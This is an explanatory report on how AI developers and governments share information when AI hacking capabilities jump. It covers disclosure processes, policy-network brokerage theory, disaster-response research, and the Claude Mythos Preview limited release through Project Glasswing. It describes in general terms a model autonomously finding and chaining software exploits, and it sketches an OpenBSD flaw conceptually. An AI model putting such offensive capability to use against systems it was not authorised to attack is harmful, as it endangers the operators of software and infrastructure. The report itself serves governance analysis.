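# How AI regulators and developers coordinate when AI capabilities jump

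## What a sudden jump in capability demands of governments and developers

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sometimes one of their models turns out to be able to do something dangerous that earlier models could not, such as breaking into a corporate network without human guidance. The developer is normally the first to know, but governments hold most of the powers to respond. They can order their own agencies to repair weak systems, warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, and prosecute people who misuse the technology. How well the response goes depends a good deal on what developers and governments tell each other, and how soon.

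Suppose a developer's testers find, a month before a planned release, that a new model can discover and exploit flaws in very widely used software. The company has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when. The software's maintainers can fix the flaws, but every additional recipient is another possible leak. Officials cannot check a one-page summary, while giving them full access to the model puts trade secrets at risk and creates a second place from which it could be stolen. Early results are often wrong, but waiting too long to share them leaves no time to patch the software. Officials, for their part, receive a claim about a model they have never used from a company with a financial stake in their response. They can ask for a delay, warn infrastructure operators or wait for better evidence, and they may have to choose before any is available.

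### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is larger or earlier than governments and developers had prepared for. Because the definition depends on preparation, a steep rise that everyone planned for is not a jump, but steady progress can produce one if planners relied on an old estimate of its pace.

Three years before the events of 2026, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, so regulators need to monitor development itself through registration and reporting. It also suggested a standard under which developers would avoid large jumps between one generation of models and the next. Governments have since made several kinds of preparations. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists safety institutes, safety frameworks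 that developers write for themselves, compulsory reports of serious incidents, and updates to national risk registers and response plans. It also finds that no existing resource matches a wide range of plausible AI scenarios to the response each would require, so in practice it is often unclear what being prepared means.

The best-measured example comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, describes how it tracks models' hacking ability. AISI estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of hacking tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months.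 By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months.

A quantity that doubles every $d$ months grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the second about 5.9 times. If the second was correct, a ministry that planned on the first would have underestimated growth by a factor of about two within a year. Two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

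It is harder to say how far they exceeded them. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so the tasks could not show the limits of what the models can do. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), which keeps scores comparable over time but understates what a model can do with more tokens. AISI could not tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. It is clearer that the responders were surprised. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in an emailed statement carried by longform.social that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected".

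### How a jump comes to light

Developers run their own tests before release, and the large ones have written policies for what should happen if a model scores too high. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the thresholds set by Anthropic (AI Safety Levels), OpenAI (High and Critical gates) and Google DeepMind (Critical Capability Levels). If a model crosses one, the developer has committed to halt or withhold deployment until the required safeguards exist. Mengesha objects that each threshold applies only within one company and to one kind of hazard at a time. A more basic weakness is that tests mostly find the problems that testers look for.

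Outside testers can also reveal a jump in capability. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI then reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for tripping an alarm, so the result gives officials some evidence about attacks on small, weakly protected networks but doesn't show whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

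A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had failed. Capabilities can therefore jump without a new product name, and an outside tester's findings apply only to the version it tested.

Access is the other limit. METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, had "a limited window" in March 2026 to examine an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a statement reprinted in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* by the blogger thezvi. METR estimated that the length of software task the model completes half the time is at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is a wide range for an official to work with. The same post quotes Logan Graham of Anthropic,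 who wrote that the outside evaluations confirmed what the company had seen internally. If so, Anthropic learned little from the outside tests, but they gave everyone else a reason to believe its findings.

The remaining way to learn of a jump is from an incident. The victim may then know before the developer does, and it is too late to prepare quietly. AI agents breached several companies in the summer of 2026, and the White House settled its testing framework only weeks later, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

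### Who knows what, and who may do what

Information asymmetry exists when one party has information that matters to another party's decision and the other lacks it. In AI, the developer is usually the better-informed party. It has the model, the test results and the release plan, and it knows which tests it skipped. Officials have to ask for this information, and they may not know what to ask for if they do not know what the model can do.

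Governments also have secret information that developers lack. Their intelligence agencies know something of what foreign hackers are working on, and their security agencies know which failures in a power grid would do the most damage. Without this information, a developer can misjudge how much danger its own test results indicate.

Much of the American division of labour comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The main participants, there and elsewhere, are these:

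- Frontier developers control the model. They can delay a release, limit it to a small vetted group, or strengthen the safeguards.
- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department unit that tests models. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release for national security risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
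- AISI, which dates from 2023, does similar work in Britain, and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence agency. Under the order its director decides, with a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
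- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks, can issue binding directives to other agencies, and deals with operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities.
- The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and has legal powers to demand information from them.
- METR and other outside evaluators have technical skill and no legal powers. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit their access or dispense with them.
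- The Frontier Model Forum is an association of the large developers, through which they can share safety information with one another.

Nobody on this list has authority over the whole problem, which is Mengesha's central point. The executive order, for example, has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly design the testing framework, in consultation with the White House chief of staff, two presidential advisers' offices and the Commerce Department. A separate clearinghouse for software flaws is under the Treasury.

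Most of the American arrangements are also voluntary for the developer, so for now a federal agency that hears about a jump before release has usually heard because the developer chose to tell it. The order invites companies to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but states that nothing in the section authorizes a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Google and Microsoft had already agreed to provide access the month before, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Some state laws impose reporting duties, and Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a federal bill on 10 November 2026 that would make NSA review compulsory. He was still arguing for it a week later, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*,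 partly because he says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to stand in for government.

### From detection to review

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, divides the job into detection, escalation and response. Officials receive information about a threat, recognise it as one and pass it to their seniors, and then intervene in time to matter. This scheme starts when information reaches the government, but in a capability jump a good deal happens before that inside the company, and more happens afterwards in public. A fuller sequence has six steps: detect, notify, assess, decide, tell the public and review. Real episodes do not always follow this order, since the public may learn of an incident before officials do.

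Once somebody has detected what a model can do, the next step is notification, which means getting that finding to people who can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a process for this in the United States, modelled on how cybersecurity already handles software flaws. A "finder", either a developer or an independent researcher, reports to one government coordinator, who passes serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and firms that can address them. All of this happens before the public is told. In one of the paper's worked examples, a developer finds an offensive hacking capability before release, and the government and the company then use that capability to protect critical infrastructure.

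The hard part is defining what should be reported. If the definition is vague, some companies will report everything to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator. Others will not report because they fear that the legal protection for people who do will not cover them.

Assessment requires private knowledge from both the developer and the government. The developer can show that a model completes a simulated attack, and the government has a better idea of who would try the attack on a real network and how well that network would withstand it. Assessment also takes time, and the developer may keep improving the model in the meantime.

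After a jump, the company decides whether to release the model, wait, or begin with a vetted group, while agencies decide what to patch and whom to warn. One choice can undercut another. Mengesha points out that false alarms use up credibility and build pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm accumulate. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a reason to treat the two errors differently. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so he classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

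His argument concerns models that could cause a catastrophe or help build models that could, and a model that can break into weakly defended networks may not be one of them. Even so, a delay is easier to reverse than a release, because a company cannot recall copies of a model that strangers have already downloaded. But delay also keeps the model from defenders, who could use it to find the same flaws before attackers do.

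Telling the public involves a similar trade-off. An early announcement can alert attackers to unfixed flaws, while a late one leaves every organisation outside the vetted group unprotected. The American government has tended to disclose little. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the testing framework the White House completed in August 2026 was still unpublished in September, and the Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. This leaves outsiders with little means of judging whether the earlier steps worked.

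In a review, the participants establish who knew what and when, then revise their thresholds and plans accordingly. AISI made a small revision of this kind on its own when it cut its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. Mengesha doubts that companies and agencies will learn larger lessons as easily while they keep their crisis plans to themselves. He argues that in an emergency they will either be having the critical conversations for the first time or having them without knowing how the other parties reason.

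## What research on policy networks says about brokers and bridging ties

Mengesha's worry is partly about who regularly talks to whom. Political scientists and sociologists have studied this for decades, mostly in fields far from AI. A policy network consists of the organisations that try to shape or carry out policy on an issue and the contacts between them, which are called ties. An external shock is an event from outside the network's normal business, such as a hurricane or a terrorist attack, that forces its members to act or to change their contacts. A capability jump fits this definition a little awkwardly because it starts inside one of the members, but for the others it is much like an external shock.

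### Weak ties and structural holes

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published research on how people find jobs. Berardo and Scholz recount in *Self-Organizing Policy Networks* (2010) that the most valuable information came from contacts whose circles overlapped little with the job seeker's own. Granovetter called these contacts weak ties. Close friends mostly know the same people and hear the same news, so one more close friend adds little new information.

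Later writers separated the strength of a tie from its position. A bonding tie is a contact within a close group whose members know one another. A bridging tie joins two groups that have few or no other contacts between them. Bridging ties are often weak, but they can be strong. If an official and a laboratory director speak every day, and nobody else in either organisation speaks to the other side, their tie is both strong and bridging. Bonding ties bring less new information but make it easier to check. Someone who hears the same claim from three members of the group can compare their versions, and a member who misleads one of them will soon have trouble with the others.

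The sociologist Ronald Burt called the gap between two unconnected groups a structural hole. A broker is a person or organisation that passes information or arranges agreement between the groups. Burt focused on the broker's competitive advantage, which comes from hearing from both sides early and having some control over what each learns about the other. The two groups do not necessarily benefit as well.

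Frontier AI has many structural holes. A developer's model testers probably don't know anyone who runs a rural hospital's computers. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, deals with both hospitals and technology companies, so it can pass a warning from one to the other.

### Five kinds of broker

Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez (1989) classified brokers by which of three parties belong to the same group: the source of the information, the broker who passes it on, and the recipient. *Information seeking for making evidence-informed decisions*, a study of staff at a Canadian public health department, used their scheme to see who carried research findings between colleagues. The AI examples below illustrate the roles and do not describe particular events.

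| Role | Group membership | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All three belong to one group | CISA passes an NSA warning to the Commerce Department |
| Gatekeeper | Broker and recipient share a group; the source is an outsider | AISI tests an American company's model and briefs other British departments |
| Representative | Source and broker share a group; the recipient is an outsider | A developer's policy staff take a finding from its testers to CAISI |
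| Consultant | Source and recipient share a group; the broker is an outsider | METR finds a fault in a common test while working with one developer and warns another |
| Liaison | All three belong to different groups | METR examines a developer's model and explains the result to officials |

The labels depend on how one defines the groups. When AISI briefs an American agency about a developer's model, it is a gatekeeper if all governments count as one group, but a liaison if each country is its own group.

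The classification is useful mainly because it shows where a broker's loyalties are likely to lie. A company's policy staff work for the company, so an official who hears of a jump only through them gets the company's account of it. CAISI can ask the developer the government's own questions, but the developer has to assume that others in government will hear whatever it tells CAISI. An outside evaluator belongs to neither side, which may make it easier for both to accept but also means that neither has much duty to protect it when its findings are unwelcome.

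### Measuring a broker's position

Network researchers measure how much a network depends on a given member with a quantity called betweenness. For a member $v$,

$$b(v)=\sum_{s<t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where the sum runs over every pair $s,t$ of other members, $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between them, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those paths that pass through $v$. If every shortest path between two members runs through $v$, the pair adds 1 to the score. If half of them do, it adds ½.

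In a hypothetical network of seven organizations, developers A, B and C have no ties to one another. Agencies P, Q and R all have ties to each other. An evaluator, E, has ties to A, B, C and P.

The six members other than E form 15 pairs. In the three pairs of developers and the nine pairs of a developer and an agency, the two members can reach each other only through E, so E has a betweenness of 12. The three pairs of agencies don't need E. In Gould and Fernandez's terms, E is a consultant between A and B and a liaison between A and P. P is the gatekeeper for Q and R, and has a betweenness of 8 because each of them needs P to reach E and the three developers.

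If A and P start to talk directly, A's shortest routes to P, Q and R no longer pass through E, and E's betweenness falls from 12 to 9. The direct tie matters more in practice if E closes down, loses its access or is too busy to answer.

| | Without the tie A–P | With the tie A–P |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that E lies between | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Pairs still in contact if E disappears | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
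| Developers that can still reach an agency | None | A |

When a large developer signs its own agreement with an agency, the agreement can keep the two in contact during an emergency, but smaller companies that rely on a shared evaluator are no better protected than before.

Adding a tie between E and Q instead would help with the other weak point, P. R would then have two equally short routes to E, one through P and one through Q, so P and Q would each receive half the credit. P's betweenness would fall from 8 to 2, and the agencies would still hear from the developers if P's staff were unavailable.

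Betweenness weights every pair equally, although a developer with a newly dangerous model has more to tell P than C has to tell Q. It also counts paths through members that don't pass on what they hear. If E has signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids it to share A's results, E still scores 12, but nothing about A's model reaches the agencies through E.

### Ties for coordination and ties for mistrust

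A network with many bridging ties spreads information efficiently. Berardo and Scholz's risk hypothesis uses a game-theoretic model to propose when network members would prefer a different structure.

Each of $n$ players either cooperates or defects. A cooperator earns 1 for every other player who cooperates and loses $r$ for every player who defects. A defector earns $r$ for every player who cooperates and nothing from the rest. If $k$ of the $n-1$ others cooperate, then cooperating pays $k-r(n-1-k)$ and defecting pays $rk$. The difference is $k-r(n-1)$, so cooperating is the better choice only when

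$$\frac{k}{n-1}>r.$$

In words, the share of the others who cooperate has to be larger than $r$.

For example, three developers might be deciding whether to warn one another about a safeguard bypass, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. If $r$ is 0.4, a company gains by sharing as long as at least one of the others shares. If $r$ is 0.7, it gains only if both of the others share. If $r$ is 1.2, it does better by keeping quiet whatever the others do, although all three would be better off if everyone shared. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when $r$ is above 1.

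When $r$ is low, nobody gains by cheating, and the players mostly need to know what the others will do. The risk hypothesis predicts that they will then look for bridging ties, especially to partners who already have many contacts. When $r$ is high, they need to know whom they can believe, so the hypothesis predicts that they will prefer bonding ties. These include reciprocal ties, in which each side relies on the other, and closed triangles, in which a player's two partners also know each other. Both make defection easier to notice and punish.

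Berardo and Scholz tested this with surveys from 1999 and 2001 of organisations that dealt with water policy in ten American estuaries. Respondents named up to three contacts they had relied on most in the past year. The first survey covered 194 organisations, of which 125 remained in the data in 2001. Between the two surveys, these 125 organisations kept 89 ties, dropped 108 and formed 146 new ones. Berardo and Scholz used a statistical model of those changes to estimate what kinds of partner the organisations were looking for.

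The organisations tended to seek out popular partners. Other things equal, an organisation had about a 10% chance of choosing a given contact that nobody else had named, and a 37% chance if eight others had named it. An existing tie in one direction also raised the chance of a tie in the other from 10% to 18%. The evidence for closed triangles was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. An organisation's trust in others rose or fell with the trust levels of the partners it relied on, but trust did not noticeably affect whom it chose.

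The hypothesis predicts this preference for popular partners in low-risk problems, and Berardo and Scholz expected these new policy arenas to be low-risk. Their data therefore provide little evidence about the half of the hypothesis that matters most where partners may defect. Berardo (2014) noted in *The evolution of self-organizing communication networks in high-risk social-ecological systems* that earlier tests had come from low-risk arenas. *Policy Coordination in an Ecology of Water Management Games*, a study of water policy around San Francisco Bay, provides some support for the half about defection. It found that closed patterns of contact departed most from its statistical model's predictions, and interpreted this as consistent with the idea that closure helps solve cooperation problems.

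The estuary study shows which partners organisations chose, but not whether those choices led to cleaner water. An agency that everyone consults may be popular because it has money to give away, although the model found that being a government body made no significant difference.

### Which kind of problem is a capability jump?

A jump brings several problems at once, and they differ in how much anyone gains by defecting.

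When a new model finds a flaw in a piece of software, telling the maintainer is close to a coordination problem. The AI developer and the maintainer both want the flaw fixed before attackers learn of it, and the main difficulty is finding the right person quickly, so they need a well-connected broker.

Holding back a release is closer to the other end. Suppose two developers both have a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and each would prefer that both wait. If only one waits, it loses customers. A broker can tell each company what the other has promised, but it can't make the promise worth keeping. The companies would also want a way to check on each other and something to lose by cheating.

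Telling the government falls somewhere in between, depending on what the government does with the news. The developer loses little by reporting early if officials use the report to warn hospitals and power companies, but it loses a lot if they use it to delay that developer while its less forthcoming rivals go ahead. So $r$ depends partly on policy. An agency that treats early reporters fairly can turn a high-risk problem into a lower-risk one, probably with less effort than building trust from nothing.

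Berardo and Scholz suspect that a new policy network begins with bridging ties and easier problems, then moves to bonding ties as it takes on riskier ones. If they are right, a capability jump is hard on a young network because it can raise a high-risk problem, such as a joint delay, when members have had time to build only the bridging ties that suit low-risk problems.

### What happens to networks in an emergency

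Estuary policy develops over years, while emergency response more closely matches the pace of a capability jump. Researchers have reconstructed who talked to whom during several disasters.

Comfort and Kapucu, in *Inter-organizational coordination in extreme events*, studied the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which many organisations had to act together across jurisdictions under stress and tight time limits. Besides the emergency services, the responders in New York included religious groups, medical clinics, the electricity company Consolidated Edison and the New York Stock Exchange.

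*Emergent Coordination in the World Trade Center Disaster* used radio traffic from that day to identify the people who did most to connect others, then checked whether their jobs included coordinating communication. Most had no such formal role, whether or not their organisation's mission included emergency response. But people with a formal coordinating role were substantially more likely than others to end up coordinating. Petrescu-Prahova concludes in *Emergent Coordinators* that these results are a problem for any response policy that uses official status to predict who will do what after the event.

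Formal coordinators still matter. In computer simulations based on the communications of 17 groups of World Trade Center responders, removing people in formal coordinating roles was particularly damaging, as was removing those with the most contacts. Every group adapted to some extent, and some became better connected than they would have been without the losses. Specialist responders were slower to adapt. The evaluator network above leaves out this kind of adaptation, because it assumes that nobody forms new ties after E disappears.

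Brokerage can also be highly concentrated. Lind, Tirado and colleagues (2011) applied Gould and Fernandez's brokerage roles to organisations that responded to Hurricane Katrina in Saint Bernard Parish, Louisiana, and Bay Saint Louis, Mississippi. A relatively small number of mainly local organisations did most of the brokerage, so a list of federal agencies would have missed many of the brokers. The AI equivalent of a local organisation may be a small team that already knows the model, or the maintainers of the affected software.

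Two forest fires allow a comparison between a response that relied heavily on existing contacts and one that had to improvise. Sweden's Västmanland fire of 2014 outgrew local resources, and officials set up a joint headquarters after it had begun. Canada's Fort McMurray fire of 2016 came under an incident command system, which places the different organisations in a single chain of command. Survey answers from the people who led and coordinated the two responses give these figures:

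| | Västmanland, 2014 | Fort McMurray, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Average contacts per person before the fire | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| Average contacts in use during the fire | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Share of contacts in use that were new | 46% | 18% |

The Canadians had twice as many contacts but used only 2.6 more each, so there seems to be a limit to how many working relationships a person can use in a crisis. They also rated their collaboration more highly, which they attributed in interviews partly to years of meetings and exercises before the fire. Meetings alone were evidently not enough. The Swedish county also had a forum that met four times a year to discuss collaboration, but one local official recalled that the group did not come together when the fire started.

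In both countries, people tended to form new contacts with those who were already well connected or held designated leading roles. They tended to revive an old contact when the two shared a colleague. This fits the risk hypothesis fairly well, which predicts that people seek popular partners for quick coordination and closed groups when they want to know whom they are dealing with. There are other possible explanations, such as that the shared colleague reminded them of each other.

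*Choose your collaborators wisely (2022)*, also on wildfire responders in Canada and Sweden, found that having more collaborative ties did not make responders more effective. Effectiveness rose when people working on the same task collaborated, or when one person handled two tasks that depended on each other. Where the chain of command was unclear, or where people lacked recent experience or earlier working relationships, it rose only if several people collaborated across several connected tasks. This suggests that when AI capabilities jump, agencies should connect the people who test a model with the people who patch the systems it can attack. Holding more meetings between companies and government in general may achieve much less.

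None of these studies assigned brokers at random, and people may attract contacts because they are capable. The two fires differed in size and in many other ways besides the number of prior contacts, and the responders rated their own collaboration. The World Trade Center records don't depend on memory, but they cover only radio calls and miss what people told each other face to face.

Researchers can still learn a lot by comparing a plan with what happened. In *What Have We Learned since September 11, 2001?*, Hu, Knox and Kapucu (2014) compared the network in formal disaster plans with the one that responded to the Boston Marathon bombings. Outsiders could make the same comparison for an AI incident only if they could read the plan.

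### A broker among competitors

In American aviation, competing airlines trust a broker with sensitive safety data. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, pools the data under the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). A hazard may occur too rarely at each airline for any of them to recognise it, but it can stand out in the combined data. The airlines can then learn of it without showing one another their records.

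Frontier developers could pool some kinds of information in the same way, such as attempts to misuse their models or faults in common safety tests. This would work less well for a capability jump. Airlines share many recurring hazards, so removing a company's name from a report can hide where it came from. When only one developer has a model with a new ability, describing the ability may identify the developer. A pool also works best with a steady supply of routine reports, but the first sign of a jump may be a single test result.

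Any arrangement of this kind gives the broker power. The broker can become a bottleneck if everything has to pass through a small staff. It can also filter what it passes on, which is hard to detect for people who have no other source. It may also have its own interests. Berardo and Scholz note that a central coordinator can steer the others towards an outcome that suits it, and that the whole group suffers if the coordinator fails or makes a poor choice. An evaluator that depends on developers for access has a reason to avoid offending them, even if it never changes a result. A second route to the same information, like the tie between A and P in the example, gives some protection against all of these problems.

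### Brokers in AI governance

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, applies these ideas to relations between states and argues that middle powers can broker between the United States and China. Tran reasons that even full access to a modern AI model may not reveal why it produces a given output, so governments rely instead on certificates, audits and required disclosures. In Tran's view, the United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, so a technically capable third country whose procedures both accept can gain influence by certifying and translating between them.

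Tran gives three cases. South Korea delays and hedges. It is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and it negotiated waivers from American export controls to keep its factories in China supplied. Singapore cooperates with different powers on different subjects and offers audit and certification schemes that work across their rules. India tries to change what the discussion is about, as when it used the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi to bring development and inclusion into debates that others had framed around security.

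Singapore comes closest to brokerage in the sense used here, because its procedures could let one side rely on something it can't check for itself. South Korea's leverage seems to come mostly from making chips that both powers need. Tran likewise attributes that kind of influence more to closeness to the most powerful members than to bridging separate groups. The United States and China also have many direct ties, so a country between them is in the same position as E after A and P are tied, with some influence but no monopoly. Tran uses network theory to think about the cases and doesn't measure any ties.

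Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, also reason from the shape of a network. They oppose a single global regulator and prefer a "network of networks", by analogy with the internet, where traffic can take another route if one point fails. This is a sensible way to avoid depending on one broker, but unlike routers, officials tire of too many meetings. The wildfire responders could use only so many contacts at once, and when AI capabilities jump, an official who has to inform six overlapping forums may lose time that a single telephone call would have saved.

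Tran leaves the measurement to future research. The estuary survey asked organisations to name the three contacts they had relied on most in the past year, and that question would need only slight changes for AI developers and the agencies that deal with them. Researchers would learn most by asking it before and after a jump in capabilities, although the intelligence agencies would probably decline to answer.

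## Claude Mythos Preview: telling governments and defenders before the public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, weeks after warning American officials about it, and gave the model only to organisations it had picked to repair important software. Anthropic was the source of the information about the model and also decided whom to tell. Its approach combined a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small vetted group first and to everyone later, if at all, with the coordinated disclosure already used in cybersecurity for software flaws.

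### From training to announcement

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic writes that early results during training worried it enough to hold a 24-hour internal review before staff could use the model widely. Anthropic had never held such a review before, and it wanted to be sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Over the following weeks, testers found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

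Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent. The researchers had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the testers worried most that the model could also chain such exploits into a complete attack, and this skill was a primary reason for the limited release.

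The date officials first heard is less certain. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions "ongoing discussions" with American officials but gives no dates. Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026), published on 10 April, cited a report that the company had warned officials at least a month before. If so, the warning came within about two weeks of the day staff began using the model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described private warnings to top officials on 29 March that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

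By then the public had already learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. The company blamed human error. The draft already included the plan to let defenders use the model first, which is some evidence against the claim some analysts made after the launch that the limited release was mainly marketing. But Anthropic also wrote in the draft that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, so caution may not have been the only motive.

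According to the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to hold the model back, and the overall risk of catastrophe from the model was low. Anthropic therefore made the most important protective decision of the episode at its own discretion, and none of the thresholds that developers have written for such moments forced it. Another company with the same test results and policy could have released the model to everyone.

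### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

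The partners could use Mythos Preview only for defence. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

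A company that owns its code can search it with the model and repair whatever turns up. Open-source software takes a longer route because volunteers often maintain it and Anthropic does much of the searching. Carlini and colleagues and the company's later updates describe these steps:

1. The model runs in a sealed environment with a copy of the software. It ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting flaw, and separate copies of the model then search different files, starting with the likeliest.
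2. Another copy reads each resulting report and discards those that are technically correct but trivial.
3. Human experts, mostly from outside security firms, reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity and check whether a fix already exists.
4. Anthropic sends a detailed report to the maintainers, who write and release a patch.
5. Anthropic publishes the details about 45 days after the patch, or 90 days after reporting the flaw if no patch has appeared.

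Outsiders can't check a claim about a flaw that has to stay secret. Anthropic therefore published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports, which are short strings computed from the text. Anyone who later receives a full report can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the report by April. A matching hash doesn't show that the finding was important.

One of the first flaws to complete this process was a 27-year-old weakness in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers number the data they exchange over the internet with 32-bit integers. OpenBSD compared two such numbers by subtracting one from the other, which works as long as they are less than $2^{31}$ apart. Because of a missing check, an attacker could send a number roughly $2^{31}$ away from the real ones. The subtraction then overflowed, and the system treated the number as both too low and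 too high, wrote to an invalid memory address and crashed. A thousand runs of the search cost under $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other flaws.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The public figures for Glasswing count different things. The table gives the main ones from Anthropic's 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Figure | What it counts | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|
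| 271 | Flaws that Mozilla found in Firefox 150 while testing the model | All |
| 2,000 | Bugs of any severity in Cloudflare's most important systems, 400 of them high or critical | No figure |
| Over 10,000 | High- or critical-severity flaws found across about 50 partners | No figure |
| 530 | High- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers | 75 |

The figure of 10,000 is the most often repeated and the hardest to check. It is the total of what many organisations found in their own code, most of which outsiders can't see. Anthropic attributes it to the partners in one place and to the partners and itself in another.

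The open-source figures are more informative because they show how many flaws reached each stage. The model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. If the same share holds for the rest, the scan had found about $6{,}202 \times 0.624 \approx 3{,}870$ serious flaws. The 75 patches amount to 14% of the serious flaws reported to maintainers and about 2% of the estimated total.

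The model's severity ratings also looked better in April, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The later sample is almost nine times larger, and more than a third of its supposedly serious flaws were milder or not real. The two samples may also differ in other ways.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90-day period, some fix flaws without announcing it, and the volume of reports was overwhelming people who were already overworked. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because, Anthropic says, they were repairing their own code. This is consistent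 with the wildfire research on connected tasks. A volunteer gets a report from a stranger and has to fit the repair around a day job, whereas a Mozilla engineer who finds a flaw in Firefox can ask a colleague to fix it.

A patch also protects only those who install it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview can turn public flaws that are not yet widely patched into working exploits. Attackers with a similar model can therefore use each announced patch to develop exploits, and the organisations that update slowest, often the smallest ones, are exposed for longest.

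### Was the jump overstated?

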